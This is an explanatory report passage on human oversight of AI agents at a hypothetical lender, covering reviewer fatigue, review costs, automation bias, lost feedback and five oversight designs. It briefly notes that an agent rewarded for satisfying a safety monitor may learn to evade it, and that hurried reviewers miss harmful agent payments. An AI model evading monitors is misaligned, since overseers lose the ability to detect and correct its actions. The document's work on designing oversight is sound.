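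Thirty-six seconds can be enough to judge one request. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers using the best display took a median of 33 seconds and caught about three-quarters of the malicious requests. But they judged only 12 requests each, while the officer would judge 800 a day, and approval fatigue would probably lower her catch rate.

A team that can handle the average workload can also be overloaded at peak times. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) calculates how many transactions an automated fraud policy would send to people. In one dataset the average was 46%, which is within the capacity of a team that can review 50%, but the load exceeded 50% in about 41% of the periods tested. Four officers at the lender could keep up on most days and fall behind after a bank holiday. If the load doubled to 200 reviews an hour, they would have 72 seconds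 for each.

In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue that when agents generate decisions far faster than a person can properly verify them, someone still has the authority to approve each decision, but nobody has the capacity to understand it. The single officer can verify 30 of the 100 decisions that agents generate each hour. The approval log looks the same whether or not the officer understood a decision, so the compliance manager's complete record may be of little use in court.

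The paper also argues that automated checks make this worse, because busy reviewers look at the passed checks instead of the underlying documents. It is conceptual and has no data on reviewers. Even if it is right about what officers understand, automated checks may still leave applicants better off, since a check that stops most wrong payments reduces harm however well the officer understands the rest.

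A simulation shows how reviewing more actions could catch fewer dangerous ones. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) collected 125 actions by coding agents and labelled 83 of them as dangerous. Rules and a language model were used to score each action's risk, and those above a chosen score went to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer caught every dangerous action until reaching a set capacity, after which each further review lowered the catch rate by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%.

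| Reviews before fatigue sets in | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed when reviewing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Reviewing every action does worse in the simulation because Turan assumed that reviewers tire in this way, so the results can't show what share of actions would be safest for real people to review. Dangerous actions also made up two-thirds of the total, far more than in ordinary work. If harmful actions were rare and the risk scores reasonably good, the safest share to review would probably be much lower.

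The compliance manager partly creates the conflict between compliance and safety. None of the binding laws described earlier requires a person to approve every step, and software can log each action without an approval. The conflict is harder to avoid for loan decisions, because the law may require an officer to take a real part in them and her workload depends on the number of applicants.

### What human review costs

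Hiring enough officers would remove much of the time pressure, but human oversight makes up 70–75% of the variable cost of running an AI customer-service agent in banking. Tokens, the units of text for which model companies charge, make up another 20–25%. These figures, which Wei You Pan quoted in The Business Times, come from McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026).

The figures exclude fixed costs such as infrastructure and the staff who maintain the agent. McKinsey presents them as its own analysis but doesn't explain the method. It notes that token costs are much more significant for tasks such as writing code, so the figures are a rough guide to one kind of work.

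They do show why a lender would be tempted to cut reviews. If review costs are proportional to the number of reviews, halving the reviews would cut the agent's variable costs by about 36%, while halving the token price would cut them by only about 11%. McKinsey advises companies to reduce the number of exceptions and simplify reviews. Showing the officer the relevant line of the payslip would usefully simplify her review, but removing the payslip from her screen would save time by making the review worse.

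An agent can be a good investment even when reviewing its work is expensive. McKinsey expects experts to review 10–20% of agents' runs when banks sign up new customers. In its illustration of opening an account, two to four teams of people oversee five to seven agents, yet the total cost per customer can fall from about $50–150 to about $10–30.

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, argues that meaningful oversight takes the same time, attention and expertise that agencies hoped to save by adopting general-purpose AI. Whether that is true depends on how much easier a result is to check than to produce. Comparing two account numbers takes seconds. But if an officer needs 20 minutes to assess an application herself and 15 to check the agent's assessment properly, reviewing every file saves at most a quarter of her time. If she reviews one file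 in ten, she averages 1.5 minutes per file, but nine files in ten go out without her checking them.

### Confidence that lowers vigilance

An officer who has seen the agent read 500 payslips correctly has good reason to trust it, but she may check the next one less carefully. Her trust can cancel out an improvement in the agent. Suppose the agent gets 100 of 10,000 files wrong and she catches 80 of them, so 20 errors get through. A better version gets only 50 wrong, but because she trusts it more she catches half of them, so 25 get through.

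The lender could make approval take more thought. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking the reviewer, at high-stakes moments, what assumption her approval rests on. They also suggest letting her decide when, or whether, to see the agent's output. Buçinca and colleagues found that the designs that reduced overreliance the most were the ones people liked and trusted least. Officers may therefore resent the extra step, especially when nearly every file is correct.

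If the question takes 20 seconds to answer, asking it in all 100 reviews adds 33 minutes of work each hour, while asking it only before 25 payments adds about eight. Applicants also wait longer and never learn which errors the delay prevented.

### What the agent can't learn from a blocked action

When an officer refuses a loan, the lender doesn't find out whether the applicant would have repaid. Suppose officers refuse 100 borderline applicants, 80 of whom would have repaid. An agent trained on those decisions learns to refuse all similar applicants, and no later repayment will correct it. If the officers are too generous, the lender eventually sees the defaults. The lender's records will therefore contain more evidence of decisions that were too generous than of ones that were too strict.

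The lender could learn more by approving a few borderline applicants at random. If it lent ten of them £1,000 each, about two would probably fail to repay. The lender would lose at most about £2,000, but those two people would have debts they couldn't afford. With other actions, the lender learns just as much from blocking them as from completing them. If the officer stops a payment because the account number differs from the one on the application, the lender already knows the right answer and would learn nothing more by sending the money.

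Agents also get no corrections on cases they never handle. Suppose the lender sends every foreign payslip straight to an officer because the agent misreads so many. This protects applicants, but the agent no longer reads these payslips, so nobody can correct its readings. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, recommend reserving a proportion of decisions for people. They expect this to keep reviewers engaged and skilled, and to produce useful training data.

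The lender could combine both aims by having the agent record an income figure that nobody sees or uses until the officer has worked out her own. The lender can then use the difference to correct the agent without putting the applicant at risk. But the officer has to do the whole assessment herself, and the lender can't learn from this how the applicant would have replied to the agent's letter or what the agent would have done next.

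An automated safety check raises a related problem. Its verdicts could provide many labelled mistakes to learn from, but Reid and colleagues advise developers to keep safety monitors' scores out of training, since an agent rewarded for satisfying a monitor may learn to evade it. A lender that follows this advice gives up some feedback to keep its check reliable. It could train on one check and keep another for testing, but if the two are similar, an agent that learns to evade the first may also evade the second.

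### When officers must be free to disagree

If the law requires an officer to take a real part in a decision, she must be free to override the agent's recommendation, and she will sometimes be wrong when she does. Once the agent's accuracy passes the break-even point worked out earlier, her changes lower overall accuracy, even if she corrects some serious mistakes.

Involving several officers can also make decisions less consistent. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of research on running machine-learning systems, notes that reviewers may interpret correctness and acceptable risk differently. Turan's simulation suggests how large these differences might be. A language model played three reviewers judging the 125 actions, and the pragmatic reviewer rated 87 as safe while the cautious one rated only 45 safe. If loan officers differed that much over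 borderline applications, one would approve about 70% and another 36%. Real officers may agree much more closely, but two applicants with identical finances could still get different decisions because different officers read their files.

The lender could improve consistency with detailed rules, such as refusing every loan whose repayments would take more than 30% of an applicant's income. But if the rules leave the officer no choice, her involvement adds little to what software could do, and a court may doubt that she took part in the decision. As a compromise, the lender could let her depart from the rules if she writes down a reason, and have a second officer read a sample of her decisions, including those that follow the rules, so that she can't avoid scrutiny by following them.

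### Recording reviewers and applicants

Feedback is more useful when the lender keeps more detail, but the people in the records may then trust the lender less. To teach the agent to read payslips, the lender needs payslips that the agent misread. Applicants supplied those documents to get a loan and may not expect the lender to use them for training.

*Agent-Native Applications* recommends that systems for recording agents' actions support redaction, limits on how long records are kept, or summaries in place of full records. The lender could remove names and employers from a payslip but keep its layout and amounts, which is enough to teach the agent about annual bonuses. But removing some other details, such as account numbers, would prevent the agent from learning from cases in which it copied them wrongly. Deleting records early would conflict with the AI Act's requirement to keep logs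 for at least six months, once that applies to the lender.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use data collected for oversight to evaluate workers' performance. A loan officer who knows that the lender times her approvals might leave each file open for two minutes without reading it. The lender could store only team averages, but then it couldn't give more weight to the decisions of officers who catch more errors when training the agent.

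### Ways to separate the goals

All these conflicts get worse when there are more reviews than people can do properly. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest setting a maximum sustainable workload for each reviewer. When the workload exceeds that limit, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) similarly proposes limiting how much material enters review. An officer who can do 30 proper reviews an hour could support 15 of the lender's 50 agents if 10% of their actions went to her. To keep all 50 running, the lender could send her only 3%.

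Using checkpoints only for irreversible actions would help the lender get down to 3%. It would also ease the conflict between compliance and safety by giving the officer time to read the payments she approves. But the law may require a person to be involved when the agent assesses an application, before any payment, and even when the lender could reverse a refusal on appeal. The lender therefore needs checkpoints on some reversible actions too. Limiting checkpoints also gives the agent fewer corrections to learn from on ordinary files.

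Sampled audits let the lender measure quality without having an officer review every file and risk changing correct decisions to wrong ones. If the agent handles 1,000 files a week and gets 2% wrong, an officer who audits 50 at random will see about one error a week. To estimate the error rate to within one percentage point, the lender needs about 750 audited files, or 15 weeks of audits. Sampling eases the conflict between compliance and quality only for decisions that the law allows the agent to make alone. It also doesn't help applicants whose files aren't audited, and it may help the others too late.

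Separate staff for legal decisions would let one officer concentrate on whether to lend while another checks payments. As Mitchell and colleagues recommend, neither officer should benefit from approving the agent's output. Separating the jobs makes each easier to do well, but both officers can miss an error such as a misread payslip if the lending officer assumes that someone else checked the income and the payment officer looks only at the account number. Separation also doesn't resolve the conflict between compliance and quality, because the lending officer must still be free to overrule an accurate agent.

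Romanchuk and Bondar propose making someone responsible for a batch of decisions or for the whole system. A manager could sensibly take responsibility for a day's address corrections after checking a sample, but if the law requires real human involvement in refusing an applicant, checking a sample of other people's files wouldn't meet that requirement.

Feedback from attentive reviewers eases the conflict between learning and safety because the lender no longer has to train its agent on officers' hurried decisions. Reid and colleagues recommend a test of how much the hurry matters. Reviewers first judge past cases with plenty of time, and the lender then compares their answers with what officers catch under a normal workload. If reviewers with plenty of time find 40 errors in a set of files and busy officers find 15, the workload probably accounts for much of the difference. Even with better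 feedback, the lender can't learn whether refused applicants would have repaid, and it has to keep their files to get that feedback.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus recommends widening an agent's autonomy as it proves reliable. Agents would need approval by default, and developers would use data on their performance to decide when to relax that requirement. Practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) largely expect to make a similar shift, from approving actions to supervising them. This approach eases several conflicts because officers have fewer reviews and the agent meets harder cases gradually, while people are still correcting it.

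It is hard to know when to give the agent more autonomy. If one payment in a thousand were harmful, the chance of 3,000 harmless payments in a row would be about 5%, so a clean record of that length is fairly good evidence that the true rate is lower. At 30 payments an hour, building that record takes 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks.

That reasoning assumes that officers notice every harmful payment. If they catch only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, an agent that makes seven harmful payments in a thousand still has about a 6% chance of making 3,000 payments without a refusal. Careless approval makes the agent look reliable, and the lender then checks it even less. To avoid this, the lender should decide how much to check by using audits and planted errors, which show how often officers miss harmful payments.

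The evidence can also go out of date. Hsu and colleagues would withdraw or narrow claims about an agent's reliability after changes such as a new model, new tools or wider permissions. McKinsey says companies often need to adjust their agents every couple of days. Many of those adjustments will be minor, but one significant change could make the lender start its 3,000 payments again.

The law may also require human involvement, however reliable the agent becomes. One person interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* worked on defence surveillance, where national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions. The interviewee said this law, rather than the technology, prevented a move to human-on-the-loop operation, and expected it to change quickly in an active conflict. For the lender, a year without errors would justify fewer checks on address corrections, but the legal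 requirements for refusing a loan would stay the same.

### Five designs compared

The table compares five designs for overseeing the lender's agents when they produce more actions than its officers can read. The entries are judgements based on the evidence so far. No design does well on every goal, so a lender will usually need more than one.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends combining forms of human oversight according to what is at stake. People would approve individual decisions that exceed a certain value or affect vulnerable people, and monitor the rest for exceptions. Others would be "over the loop", setting the system's objectives and reviewing its overall results. This lets them oversee far more decisions, but they discover harm to individuals late.

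| Design | Preventing harm | Legal compliance | Output quality | User trust | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves every action | Poor, with only seconds per action | Complete log, but courts may treat the approvals as nominal | Little improvement from hurried reviews | High, but largely undeserved | Plentiful but unreliable |
| Checkpoints for irreversible or sensitive actions | Good, if the reviewer has time and sees the evidence | Good, if loan decisions also have a checkpoint | Improves only the actions reviewed | Deserved for those actions | Less of it, but more reliable |
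| A person watches and can interrupt | Useful for slow mistakes, poor for a single payment | May meet the AI Act's oversight rules, but isn't real involvement in each loan | Lets a person redirect work early | Depends on vigilance that applicants can't see | Shows what the person noticed, but not what they missed |
| Sampled audits afterwards | Too late for the case audited, but can prevent repeats | Evidence about the system, but no human part in the original decision | Measures quality well and corrects few files | Deserved if the lender publishes good results | Very reliable, from rested reviewers with full documents |
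| Automatic decisions with a human appeal | Too late for payments | Allowed under an exception in the EU, and more widely in the UK | Corrects only the decisions people contest | Deserved if applicants know about the appeal and can use it | Useful on wrong refusals, absent on wrong approvals |
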